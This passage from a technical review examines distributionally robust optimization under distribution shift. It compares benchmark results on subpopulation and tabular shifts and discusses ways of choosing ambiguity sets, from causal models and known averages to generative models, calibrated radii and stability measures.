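The improvement in the worst state is what one would hope for from a worst-case method. But Namkoong reports that DRO was unreliable even by this measure, and that the effect of the ambiguity set differed between predicting insurance and predicting income.

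### Subpopulation shifts type by type

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They distinguish four types of subpopulation shift. In a spurious correlation, an attribute such as the background is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. In attribute imbalance, some attributes are rare in the training data, and in class imbalance, some classes are rare. The fourth type involves unseen attributes, which have no training examples.

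The algorithms in the main comparison received no attribute labels, so group DRO treated each class as a group. Its ambiguity set therefore contained only changes in class proportions. If the hypothesis is right, group DRO should help mainly on datasets with class imbalance. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the six datasets that have only one type of shift. The last column gives results for training a network normally and then retraining its final classifier on balanced classes.

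| Type of shift | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO over classes | CVaR | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| Class imbalance | MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 80.4% | 83.7% | 65.6% | 83.4% |
| Attribute imbalance | MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.4% | 64.1% | 48.2% | 65.4% |
| Attribute imbalance | MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
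| Unseen attributes | ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| Unseen attributes | Living17 (animals) | 27.7% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 31.1% |

The remaining six datasets combine class imbalance with other types of shift. Group DRO gained an average of 7.8 points over ERM across all seven datasets with class imbalance, and 0.1 points across the other five. This fits the prediction, but a large part of the 7.8-point average comes from CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, where the score rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. Without CheXpert, the average gain is 3.6 points. On two of the seven, CivilComments and NICO++, group DRO did worse than ERM.

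CVaR fits the hypothesis less well. Its uncertainty set also contains changes in class proportions if α is small enough, but it averaged 57.8% over all 12 datasets, below ERM's 59.9%. On the clinical notes it lost almost 15 points. As with Hu and colleagues' free weights, training against an adversary that can reweight individual examples seems to protect poorly against a shift between whole classes.

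Yang and colleagues then varied how networks learn features and how they learn the final classifier from them. Balancing the data used to train the classifier improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance. It made no difference for attribute imbalance, where balancing the data used to learn the features gained 1.1 points. For unseen attributes, both forms of balancing did slightly worse than ERM.

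The hypothesis predicts the failure on unseen attributes, since reweighting cannot supply missing groups. The small gains on Living17 are hard to interpret because the baseline is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 27.7% for ERM on this dataset, but *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), which tests its own newer method on nine of these datasets, reports 48.0%. This 20-point difference is far larger than any gain over ERM that Yang and colleagues found on Living17. The two papers report the same ERM figures for the other eight datasets.

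Whether a method looks robust can also depend on the metric. In the same experiments, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for some class were wrong.

### Results that the type of shift does not predict

The most direct support for the hypothesis comes from experiments that change the uncertainty set but keep the task the same. When Jo and colleagues tested on blond men with glasses, enlarging group DRO's set to allow changes within groups recovered part of the lost accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' misdrawn groups provide similar evidence, because redrawing the groups changed the result on the same images.

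The tabular benchmark is less favourable. In the 2023 version, Liu and colleagues closely examined seven source-target pairs. The table shows how much accuracy boosted trees lost, how much of that loss the decomposition attributed to concept shift, and whether DRO methods were competitive with the other methods on the target.

| Source → target | Prediction | Drop in points | Due to concept shift | DRO competitive |
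|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger → older Californians | income | 11.2 | 0% | yes |
| New York 2010 → 2017 | public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | no |
| California → Oregon | severity of accidents | 21.6 | 60% | no |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | no |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | change of address | 8.3 | 82% | yes |
| California → Puerto Rico | income | 10.3 | 89% | no |
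| New York City → Bogotá | long taxi rides | 16.1 | 100% | yes |

DRO was competitive on one of the two pairs with mostly covariate shift and on two of the five with mostly concept shift. Seven pairs are too few to estimate a rate, but among them the type of shift was a poor guide to where DRO did well.

The type of shift alone does not determine whether the target distribution lies in the uncertainty set. Suppose that 20% of taxi rides with a certain record take over 30 minutes in New York, and 50% of such rides do in Bogotá. This is a pure concept shift. Because New York has both long and short rides with this record, a set that reweights pairs of inputs and labels can make the long ones 2.5 times as common, so the set for CVaR at α = 0.4 or below contains this change. The success in Bogotá is therefore compatible with the mismatch hypothesis, although it contradicts the simpler idea that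 DRO handles covariate shift and fails on concept shift.

The age shift is harder to explain by the mismatch. In the source, 80% of people were aged 25 or under, and in the target only 20% were. The share of older people therefore quadrupled, a shift that CVaR covers at α = 0.25 and a chi-square ball covers at a radius of 2.25. DRO methods were competitive on this shift, but Liu and colleagues found that robust methods still lost a lot of accuracy.

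Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Cai and colleagues expect employment to be easier to predict for people under 25, because most of them are still in school, and the same may hold for income. Any such difference in difficulty contributes to the drop from source to target, and no training method can remove it. The hypothesis predicts an advantage over ERM on the target, but a large drop can occur with or without that advantage.

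The tuning may also have left the target outside the set. Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on source data, in which four out of five people were young. Those data give no reason to pick an α as low as 0.25.

Improvements in source accuracy also carry over better when only the inputs change. Across all methods and settings, source accuracy accounted for 84% of the variation in target accuracy in the age shift, but 4% for accidents in California and Oregon. Under a covariate shift, a developer can therefore get much of the available gain by building a more accurate model, as Taori and colleagues also observed for photographs, so DRO has less to add.

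A method that targets one kind of shift can even make another worse. Cai and colleagues examined a method for satellite images that trains a network to compute features that look alike in source and target. It reduced the loss from changed features, but the relation between those features and the labels then differed more between source and target, and overall accuracy on the target was no better than ERM's. The method is not a form of DRO, but robust training can also change a network's features and therefore the shift the network faces.

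### Rival explanations

The model class explains much of the tabular results. In an analysis of about 10,000 DRO models, Namkoong found that the choice between trees, linear models and neural networks affected performance on the target more than the ambiguity set did. The 2023 benchmark used neural networks for DRO but boosted trees for the imbalanced-data and fairness methods, so DRO's ranking in that benchmark partly reflects the ranking of neural networks. Tree-based methods did well on six of the seven targets. Their accuracy fell about as much from source to target as that of the other methods, so they probably did well because they fitted the source better.

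A better representation of the inputs can have a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, including five DRO methods, and looked at the pairs of states where the best method led by more than one point. Networks given ordinary training on features from a language model, with no further training on the target state, were best in 85% of these pairs for income, 78% for changes of address and 45% for health insurance.

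Overfitting can cancel the benefit of a well-chosen ambiguity set. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues used a set that contained the worst group from the start, but group DRO helped only after they stopped the network from fitting every training image.

Larger training sets can help even without an ambiguity set. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy when they pretrained networks on larger and more varied image collections. The proportions of groups in the data also matter. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) cites earlier work on learned weights to note that equal proportions are not always best.

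Errors in the test data can also produce puzzling results. Before Jo and colleagues corrected the labels of three bird species, both group DRO and their own method appeared to do better on the shifted version of Waterbirds than on the original.

Some methods succeed partly because they use group labels outside training. *ProME* (2026) presents a method that trains without group labels but uses them in the validation data to select a model. Jo and colleagues also select by worst-group validation accuracy. In both cases, the developer knows which groups the test will cover. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) avoids this by using no group labels in training or model selection.

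The rule for deciding when to stop training can matter more than the training method. Yang and colleagues compared rules that don't use attribute labels on six datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below that of the best possible stopping point, while stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class left it 1.8 points below. Group DRO's average advantage over ERM across the 12 datasets was only 4.6 points.

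Tuning is the alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from the mismatch. On the California to Puerto Rico pair, Liu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing settings with Californian data, and the results hardly differed. Choosing settings with labelled data from Puerto Rico clearly improved DRO. This would be expected if the main problem was a badly chosen ambiguity set, because target labels let the developer pick a set that suits the shift. But tuning with the same labels also substantially improved tree-based methods, most of which have no ambiguity set.

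## Building the set from knowledge of what changes

A developer without labelled target data may still know something about what will change. For example, a hospital may plan to order more laboratory tests, or a census may give the average age of a new population. This information can help the developer decide which distributions to include in the ambiguity set and how large to make it.

### Choosing which variables may shift

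A developer who expects only some variables to change can let the adversary reweight those variables and keep everything else as it was for each of their values. Suppose a population consists of four groups of equal size, on which a model has these losses:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 40 and over | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The model's risk is 0.35. The adversary can give any person at most twice their usual weight. If it can set weights using both age and income, it keeps only the two groups with the highest losses, and the risk rises to 0.55. If it can use only age, it keeps the people aged 40 and over, and the risk rises to 0.40. If it can use only income, it cannot raise the risk, because both income levels have an average loss of 0.35.

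If everyone in the real target is 40 or over, the risk there is 0.40. The age-only set then gives an exact certificate, and the set for both variables gives a valid but unnecessarily high one. The income-only set gives a certificate of 0.35, which is too low.

Namkoong reports two case studies of this choice, both with support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. In one, the models learned to predict income from data on people under 25. The researchers ranked the input variables by how much their distributions differed between age groups, let the adversary change only the highest-ranked ones, and measured accuracy on the worst age group. In the other, the models predicted public health insurance under the shift from Nebraska to Louisiana. The relation between income and insurance had changed most between the two states, and the adversary could change selected inputs together with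 the label. In both cases, performance varied a lot with the variables selected.

The researchers could rank the variables because they had data from both sides of the shift. In the Nebraska case, they needed labels from Louisiana to find out that the relation with income had changed most, and a developer without those labels would have to guess which relation that was.

### A change in testing policy

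Sometimes a developer knows which process will change. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. Doctors order more tests for sick patients, so the order itself helps predict the disease. If the testing policy changes, the order becomes more or less informative.

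Write A for age, Y for the disease (1 if sick, 0 if healthy) and O for the order. The set contains the distributions in which

$$P_\delta(O=1 \mid A,Y) = \sigma\big(\eta(A,Y) + \delta_1 Y + \delta_0 (1-Y)\big)$$

and everything else stays as in the source. Here η is the logarithm of the odds of a test in the source, and σ turns it back into a probability. The numbers $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ raise or lower testing among sick and healthy patients, and the developer limits their size.

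Suppose half the patients are sick, and doctors test 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, regardless of age. A model that predicts the disease whenever a doctor orders the test errs on 20% of patients. If the new policy can at most double or halve the odds of a test, then in the worst case doctors test 67% of the sick and 33% of the healthy, and the model errs on 33% of patients. A model that ignores the order would err on 50%, so the order is still worth using.

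Without a limit on δ, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, where the model is always wrong. Thams and colleagues call this shift implausible and show that a reweighting set can include it too. In the example, 20% of the sick have no test and 20% of the healthy have one, so an adversary that can keep any fifth of each group will keep exactly these patients. By contrast, a set that fixes P(Y|X) excludes even the limited change, because that change lowers the share of tested patients who are sick from 80% to 67%.

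Thams and colleagues use the set to evaluate an existing model instead of training a new one. For small shifts, they approximate the risk by a quadratic function of δ, which existing solvers can maximize efficiently. They could also estimate the risk for any δ by reweighting the source data, but large weights make that estimate unreliable, and finding the worst δ this way is a hard optimization problem. In a test on classifying gender from images, the quadratic approximation found shifts that were more harmful than those found by reweighting, took far less time and estimated accuracy more reliably.

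The set protects only against the change the developer has described. With the formula above, a policy change shifts the log-odds equally at every age. If the hospital starts testing everyone over 65, the developer needs a formula in which the shift depends on age. New laboratory equipment would fall outside the set because it changes test results, not test orders. The set has the same support as the source, so it never contains new kinds of patients.

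A developer can also hold the wrong things fixed. Suppose doctors test older patients more often, and the developer varies the testing rate while keeping the age distribution within each group, tested and untested, fixed. More testing would then make the whole population older, which no testing policy can do. The developer can still compute a worst-case risk over this set, but it may come from a population that the policy change could not produce.

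### Interventions of limited size

Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler et al., 2021) trains linear models against interventions of limited size, meaning outside influences that push some variables away from their usual values. The anchor is a recorded variable, such as the hospital or the year, whose effects in the training data show which directions these pushes may take.

A simplified version of a model from Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, illustrates what the limit does. The label Y has a cause $X_2$ and an effect $X_1$:

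$$Y = X_2 + E_Y, \qquad X_1 = Y + X_2 + E_1$$

The terms $E_Y$ and $E_1$ are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer predicts Y by $X_2 + b(X_1 - 2X_2)$, where b determines how much the prediction relies on the effect. If an intervention pushes $X_1$ by up to s, the worst-case squared error is

$$(1-b)^2 + b^2(1+s^2)$$

The best choice is b = 1/(2 + s²). When s = 0, b is 1/2, which is ERM's solution. As s grows, b approaches zero and the prediction comes to rely only on the cause. The table compares these two extremes with a model trained for s = 2.

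| Model | No intervention | Push of 2 | Push of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (b = 1/2) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 25.50 |
| Trained for s = 2 (b = 1/6) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| Cause only (b = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained for s = 2 does best if the push has the expected size. It does worse than ERM if nothing changes, and worse than the cause-only model if the push is much larger than expected.

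Relying only on causes is safe in this example because nothing hidden affects both $X_2$ and Y. When a hidden factor does affect both, Bellot and van der Schaar show that the cause-only model gets worse quickly as the factor varies more. Their method, like risk extrapolation, allows negative weights on the training domains. It can also cover changes in hidden factors if the training domains already show such changes.

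### Known averages

A developer may know some averages of the target without having any data from it. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, start from the collection Π of all distributions whose averages fall within known ranges. They then find the member of Π that is closest to the source in KL divergence, following a principle that goes back to Kullback, and take the worst case around it:

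$$P^f = \arg\min_{Q\in\Pi} \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P), \qquad \min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\Pi,\; \mathrm{KL}(P^f\|Q)\le r} R_Q(\theta)$$

Suppose a source has equal numbers of people aged 30, 40 and 50, and the average age in the target is 43. The closest distribution with this average has about 19% aged 30, 31% aged 40 and 49% aged 50. If a model's error rates for the three ages are 10%, 20% and 60%, its overall error rate on this distribution is 38%. Other distributions with the same average age give error rates between 32% and 42.5%, and a larger radius r includes more of them in the set.

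If the true average is 47 instead, every possible mix of the three ages gives an error rate of at least 48%. No radius can correct the mistake, because the adversary can use only distributions in Π, which all have an average of 43. A developer who is unsure of the average can specify a wider range, such as 40 to 48, but this makes the set larger.

The statistical guarantee also depends on the choice of $P^f$. Sutter and colleagues prove that the certificate bounds the risk under $P^f$ with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of training examples grows. The same guarantee holds for the target if the target is $P^f$, the closest distribution with the known averages. If the target is another member of Π, the developer needs a radius large enough to reach it.

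The method was tested on a dataset of 303 patients, some with heart disease. The training set had only 20 patients, drawn from the oldest fifth of the men. The method also received the average of each input and of the label over all 303 patients, accurate to 0.001. For some radii, it classified patients about as well as a logistic regression trained on the full dataset. In a simulated covariate shift, it did much better than ERM and about as well as a method that knew the exact likelihood ratios.

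Both tests supplied correct information. In the heart disease test, the averages included the overall rate of disease and came from the same patients on whom the researchers evaluated the classifier. A developer who has only demographic averages from a census would know much less.

### Sets made by generative models

Reweighting sets exclude data unlike anything in the source, while Wasserstein balls include many distributions that will never occur. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, try to avoid both problems by generating the adversary's data with a diffusion model, which learns to create data by removing noise from noisy examples. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, extend the method to other generative models.

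If $P_\phi$ is the distribution that a generator with parameters φ produces, the set is

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,P_\phi : J(\phi) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

For a diffusion model, J measures the generator's error in predicting the noise added to source examples. The adversary adjusts φ to make the generated data harder for the predictor. Whenever J exceeds ε, the algorithm increases a penalty that pulls the generator back towards the source. The predictor then trains on the generated data, and the process repeats.

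Wen and Yang prove that J, plus terms that do not depend on φ, bounds $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\phi)$. Ordinary KL balls limit the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi\,\|\,P)$, which is infinite if $P_\phi$ puts any probability outside the support of $P$. If a generator puts 10% of its probability outside the source's support and otherwise reproduces the source, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\phi)$ is −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

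As with Burg entropy, the divergence is the same wherever the new 10% lies, so limiting it does not make the new data realistic. Whether the data is realistic depends on how much the generator has learned about the structure of the data it was trained on.

In the main test, a model learned to forecast carbon emissions from electricity, using Californian data from 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets covered earlier years in California and 2021 to 2024 in Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives the mean squared error.

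| Training method | Average over test sets | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Extra generated data, no worst case | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Generative ambiguity set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The generative set had the lowest error on all 14 test sets. Adding data from an ordinary diffusion model, with no adversary, gave about three fifths of the average improvement over ERM, so much of the benefit seems to come from the generator itself and the rest from training against the worst case.

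A generator can produce data outside the support of the training data and still fail to reach the target distribution. If it can get no closer to the true worst case than a Wasserstein distance of Γ, Wen and Yang's bound on the error in finding that worst case grows by Γ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The developer cannot measure Γ without knowing the target. In the electricity test, distance from the training data was a poor guide to the error. Queensland in 2021 was the furthest away, at 0.31, and had an error of 0.0186. Queensland in 2023 was closer, at 0.20, but had a larger error of 0.0509.

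### Learning the centre and the radius

A developer with records of many past situations can train a model on them to choose where to place the set and how large to make it. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, one model predicts a distribution from the current conditions, and this distribution becomes the centre of a Wasserstein ball. A second model predicts the distance from this centre to the true distribution, which gives a provisional radius.

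A calibration step then corrects the radius. The developer takes T further situations in which the true distribution is known and records how much the actual distance exceeded the predicted one in each. For a target of 95%, the correction is the k-th smallest of these differences, where k is 0.95(T + 1), rounded up. With 99 situations, it is the 95th smallest. With fewer than 19, k is larger than T and the radius has to be infinite. A test on real stock and bond portfolios had only 12 calibration situations, so its radius was infinite.

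The calibrated ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%, provided the new situation is exchangeable with the calibration situations. Exchangeability holds, for instance, if all the situations are independent draws from the same source.

A simulation in the same paper tested what happens without this condition. It measured coverage, the percentage of simulated situations in which the ambiguity set contained the true distribution. It included 1,000 situations of each of four types: conditions between those already observed, conditions below the observed range, conditions above it, and cases where the predictive model was deliberately misspecified, so that it misrepresented the true distribution.

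| Set, aiming for 95% | Between observed conditions | Unseen low region | Unseen high region | Misspecified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned centre, calibrated radius | 94.7% | 91.0% | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| The same with a safety margin | 99.1% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 33.2% |
| Centre from observed data, ignoring conditions | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 68.9% |

Calibrating the set on past variation worked for new variation only when the two were alike. With the learned centre, the set reached its target coverage between the observed conditions, fell short in the unseen regions and nearly always missed the true distribution when the model was misspecified. With the simpler centre, the set kept its coverage in both unseen regions, so calibration alone does not explain the shortfall there. The learned centre evidently extrapolated badly. Adding a safety margin restored coverage in the unseen regions,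 but not when the model was misspecified.

The percentages are based on an approximate distance, because exact Wasserstein distances take a lot of computation in several dimensions. In ten cases from a related portfolio simulation, the approximation differed from a more exact calculation by 25% on average. Small differences in coverage therefore mean little, but this kind of error is unlikely to explain a fall from 94.7% to 19.4%.

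Good coverage also does not ensure better decisions. In the portfolio simulation, calibration raised coverage from 81% to 95% without changing the average regret of the chosen portfolios.

Coverage can recover after a shift if the radius keeps adapting to new data. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 time points with an abrupt change, a set with a fixed calibrated radius covered the true distribution 59% of the time and never recovered. A rule that adapted the radius as data arrived achieved 95% coverage, but needed 123 observations after the change to recover. A rule that gave more weight to recent data had almost the same coverage but needed 292 observations to recover.

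### Correcting the set with held-out outcomes

Recent outcomes can also show where a model's predicted probabilities are wrong. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses these errors to change the shape of the set as well as its centre. The method applies to outcomes that are a single number, such as the duration of a power outage.

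Suppose a model predicts that half of all outages under certain conditions will end within 10 hours, and 70% within 16 hours. In held-out data, only half end within 16 hours. The correction therefore moves the predicted median from 10 to 16 hours. Doing this at every probability level gives a map T from predicted to corrected durations:

$$T(y) = F^{-1}\big(G^{-1}(F(y))\big)$$

Here F(y) is the predicted probability of an outage of at most y hours. G(u) is the share of held-out outcomes that fall within the range the model gave a probability of u. In the example, G(0.7) = 0.5, so T(10) = 16.

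The method applies T to every distribution in an ordinary Wasserstein ball. This moves the ball's centre and changes the distances between outcomes. If T sends 10 hours to 16 and 20 hours to 36, moving an outage from 16 to 36 hours uses only 10 hours of the adversary's budget. The set therefore extends further in ranges where the model had predicted too little spread.

The radius needed for a valid guarantee shrinks to zero as the amount of held-out data grows. If the original model has the wrong form, refitting it does not achieve this, because it stays some distance from the truth however much data there is. The guarantee requires calibration data from the target population that are independent of the data used to fit the model, so for a new population the developer needs labelled data from that population.

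In four simulations, the original model assumed a normal distribution. When the target differed only in its average, refitting the model became competitive as the calibration sample grew. When the target had uneven variance, a heavy tail or rare extreme values, the corrected sets had lower regret. Changing the distances as well as the centre helped most with the rare extreme values.

Zhou and colleagues also planned for power outages in Indianapolis. They fitted a model to data from 2014 to 2016, then updated the correction every month from 2017 on, using only earlier outages. The corrected methods had lower and more stable regret than DRO around the original model for most of the period, including on the most severe outages. The full method generally did at least as well as correcting only the predictions.

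The guarantee does not cover this test because outages from earlier months are not independent draws from the next month's distribution. The correction worked because the model's past errors predicted its later ones well. If better maintenance brought the median in the example back to 10 hours, the corrected set would stay centred on 16 until the calibration data included enough of the shorter outages.

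## Whether choosing an ambiguity set assumes the answer

The choice of an ambiguity set, made before training, can determine which model DRO selects. In the earlier example with two ages, model A errs on 10% of 30-year-olds and 30% of 40-year-olds, while model B errs on 22% of both. Suppose the set contains every population in which the share of 40-year-olds is at most u. A's worst-case error is then 10% + 20% × u, so DRO selects A if u is below 60% and B if it is above. The training data, half aged 30 and half aged 40, give no reason to prefer one value of u to another. In the example with coloured digits, the limit on the weights likewise determined whether DRO favoured colour or shape.

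DRO can't avoid assumptions about the shift by using a set that contains every distribution, because it then can't choose between classifiers. For any classifier, the adversary can pick an input and always give it a label that the classifier does not predict, so every classifier has a worst-case error of 100%. Krueger and colleagues conclude in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that, since no method can generalize to arbitrary domains, the choice of set encodes assumptions about which domains may occur.

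So one can object that DRO turns the developer's guess about the target into a guarantee. *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts* (Liu, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers behind the tabular benchmark, lists DRO among the methods that go straight from an assumption to an algorithm. DRO's assumption is that the target is near the source, and Liu answers "Not really!" to the question of whether such assumptions hold in practice.

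### Three versions of the charge

One version of the objection is that the certificate bounds the error rate in Maryland only if Maryland's distribution lies in the set. Relying on that premise is not circular, because "Maryland is in the set" and "the error rate in Maryland is at most 22%" are different statements, and the second can be true when the first is false. But the premise can be harder to check than the conclusion. To confirm that a distribution of inputs and labels lies in the set, a developer generally needs labelled examples from it. With 400 of them, the developer could estimate the error rate directly, typically to within about two percentage points, and would have little use for the certificate.

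By choosing a distance, the developer also makes an assumption about the direction of change, because the distance determines which changes count as small. A chi-square ball around the population of 30- and 40-year-olds never contains a population with 41-year-olds, however large its radius. A Wasserstein ball contains one at a smaller radius than it needs to contain the population with 80% 40-year-olds. A developer who picks chi-square has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that no new ages will appear.

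The objection is most damaging when it is about tuning, though it then applies to experiments and not to the theorems. Suppose researchers try ten radii, find that accuracy on the target ranges from 60% to 70%, and report the 70%. The target data helped choose the set, so the result does not show how well the method would do without them. Some of the results on the coloured digits came from this kind of tuning. A fairer comparison gives every method the same target labels for tuning, as Liu and colleagues did with Puerto Rico, where tree-based methods improved as well. Researchers can also choose the radius on some shifts and test it on others. Tuning on source data avoids the circularity, but those data contain no information about the shift.

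### Assuming less than a single target

A common reply is that choosing a set assumes less than naming one target distribution. ERM assumes that the target equals the source, while DRO assumes only that the target is in the set. If the set contains the source, DRO's assumption is true whenever ERM's is. For example, if the set allows 40-year-olds to make up anywhere from 20% to 80% of the population, the certificate is valid for any share in that range.

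Considering a range of populations helps the choice of model less than it helps the guarantee. Over this range, DRO selects B only because of the population with 80% 40-year-olds. A developer who pessimistically forecast that population and trained for it alone would also select B. More generally, if the risk is convex in the model's parameters and the set is convex, then under mild technical conditions the robust model is also a best model for one particular distribution in the set.

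### Evidence for the set

A premise is not circular if it has independent support. For example, a hospital that plans to order more tests knows something about the coming shift that does not depend on how any model performs.

Past disagreements between sources can also supply evidence for choosing the set. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) builds a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions representing uncertainty about the true one. The paper pairs each observed distribution of inputs, such as a hospital's patients, with each observed labelling rule, such as a radiologist's judgement, and includes all mixtures of the pairs. Three hospitals and four radiologists give 12 pairs. As in group DRO, training minimizes the largest of the 12 risks, and the developer doesn't set a radius.

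The developer can then measure the size of the set. Venkatesh and colleagues use its diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two members. They prove that with a single hospital, the diameter equals the highest rate at which any two radiologists disagree. If the two who differ most disagree on 12% of scans, the diameter is 0.12. If a model is trained on one member, its error rate on any other member is then at most the lowest error rate attainable on the first, plus 0.12 and a term for sampling error.

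However, this measurement depends on where the developer makes it. Suppose two radiologists disagree on every blurred scan and agree on all others. The diameter is 0.02 at a hospital where 2% of scans are blurred and 0.40 at one where 40% are. Venkatesh and colleagues call this the gating effect. In a simulation, they moved the inputs by a constant total variation distance of about 0.38. The distance between the joint distributions rose sharply when the inputs reached the region where the two labelling rules differed.

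A developer with data from only the first hospital would therefore measure a diameter far too small for the second. Adding data from the second hospital corrects this, but the distribution at a third hospital with a new make of scanner may still lie outside every mixture of the first two. The evidence supports the ambiguity set only to the extent that the observed hospitals and radiologists resemble future ones.

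### How large a shift a model can survive

A developer can also turn the question around and calculate how large a shift must be before the model fails. No radius is then necessary beforehand. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as

$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q \big\{ \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y \big\}$$

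where R is the cost, for instance a model's loss, and y is the highest cost that the developer can tolerate. A higher value means that only a larger shift can push the average cost to y. The dual form needs a search over just one number:

$$I_y(P) = \sup_{\lambda} \big\{ \lambda y - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}] \big\}$$

At the best λ, the most damaging small shift gives each outcome a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$, the same kind of weighting that the adversary uses in a KL ball.

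The source again has 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Model 1 is the model from the reweighting example, and model 2 has more even losses across the two groups.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on group A | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Loss on group B | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average loss in the source | 0.17 | 0.275 |
| Stability at a threshold of 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Stability at a threshold of 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.36 |

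Model 1 is more stable at the lower threshold and model 2 at the higher one. The order changes at a threshold of 0.33, where both have a stability of 0.20. A developer using DRO would see the same change at a KL radius of 0.20, with model 1 having the lower worst-case risk below that radius and model 2 above it. This happens because a model's stability at y is the radius at which its worst-case risk reaches y. Both calculations trace the same curve for each model, and the developer picks a point on it by choosing either a radius or a threshold. Robust satisficing also starts from an acceptable loss.

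The threshold is often easier to choose than the radius. Namkoong and colleagues argue that engineers can judge a tolerable error rate or financial loss from experience, while a KL radius means little to most people. They call the principled choice of a shift's size a "longstanding open problem". They compare their approach with the debate over smoking and lung cancer, where an unrecorded cause such as a hormone would have needed an unrealistically strong influence to explain away the link. That argument relied on a judgment about how strong an influence could realistically be. Likewise, a stability of 0.51 is reassuring only to someone with a reason to think larger shifts are unlikely.

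Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on US health survey data from 2015. They trained three models to predict who had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks, and set the threshold at 44% error, about three times the models' test error. They allowed only the distribution of ten core variables, such as employment and health status, to shift.

| Model | Test error | Stability |
|---|---|---|
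| Boosted trees | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |

On data from later years up to 2018, the boosted trees got substantially worse, while the other two models performed about as well as before. The trees relied heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed a lot over time. The stability measure had identified the trees as fragile using only data from 2015, on which they had the lowest average error. It was less informative about the other two models, which performed similarly in later years despite stability scores of 0.97 and 0.71.

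Estimating stability also becomes harder as the threshold rises, because the estimate depends on higher losses, which occur less often. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this for the class of distributions they study.

### The measure still needs a distance

The formula for stability has no radius, but it does use the KL divergence, which is infinite for any target with a new kind of patient. The smallest harmful shift therefore never involves such patients, however badly the model would perform on them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a related measure by Gupta and Rothenhäusler, which also uses KL and finds the smallest shift that would reverse the sign of a statistical estimate.

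Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow the adversary both to move examples and to reweight them. Changing an example from $\hat z$ with weight $\hat w$ to z with weight w costs

$$\theta_1\, w\, d(z,\hat z) + \theta_2\, \big(\varphi(w)-\varphi(\hat w)\big)_+$$

where d is the squared distance between the inputs, and changing a label costs an infinite amount. An infinite θ₁ rules out movement and an infinite θ₂ rules out reweighting. Stability is the lowest total cost at which the risk reaches the threshold.

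They used this measure to compare three small neural networks that predict income from Californian census data. One was trained ordinarily, one adversarially, and one with a modified loss that emphasizes the highest-loss examples, much like KL-based DRO. Both robust networks were more stable than the ordinary one. When the measure penalized moving the data only lightly, the adversarially trained network was the most stable, and when it penalized reweighting only lightly, the network trained with the modified loss was. The same pattern appeared in predicting health insurance and in predicting deaths from COVID-19 in Brazil.

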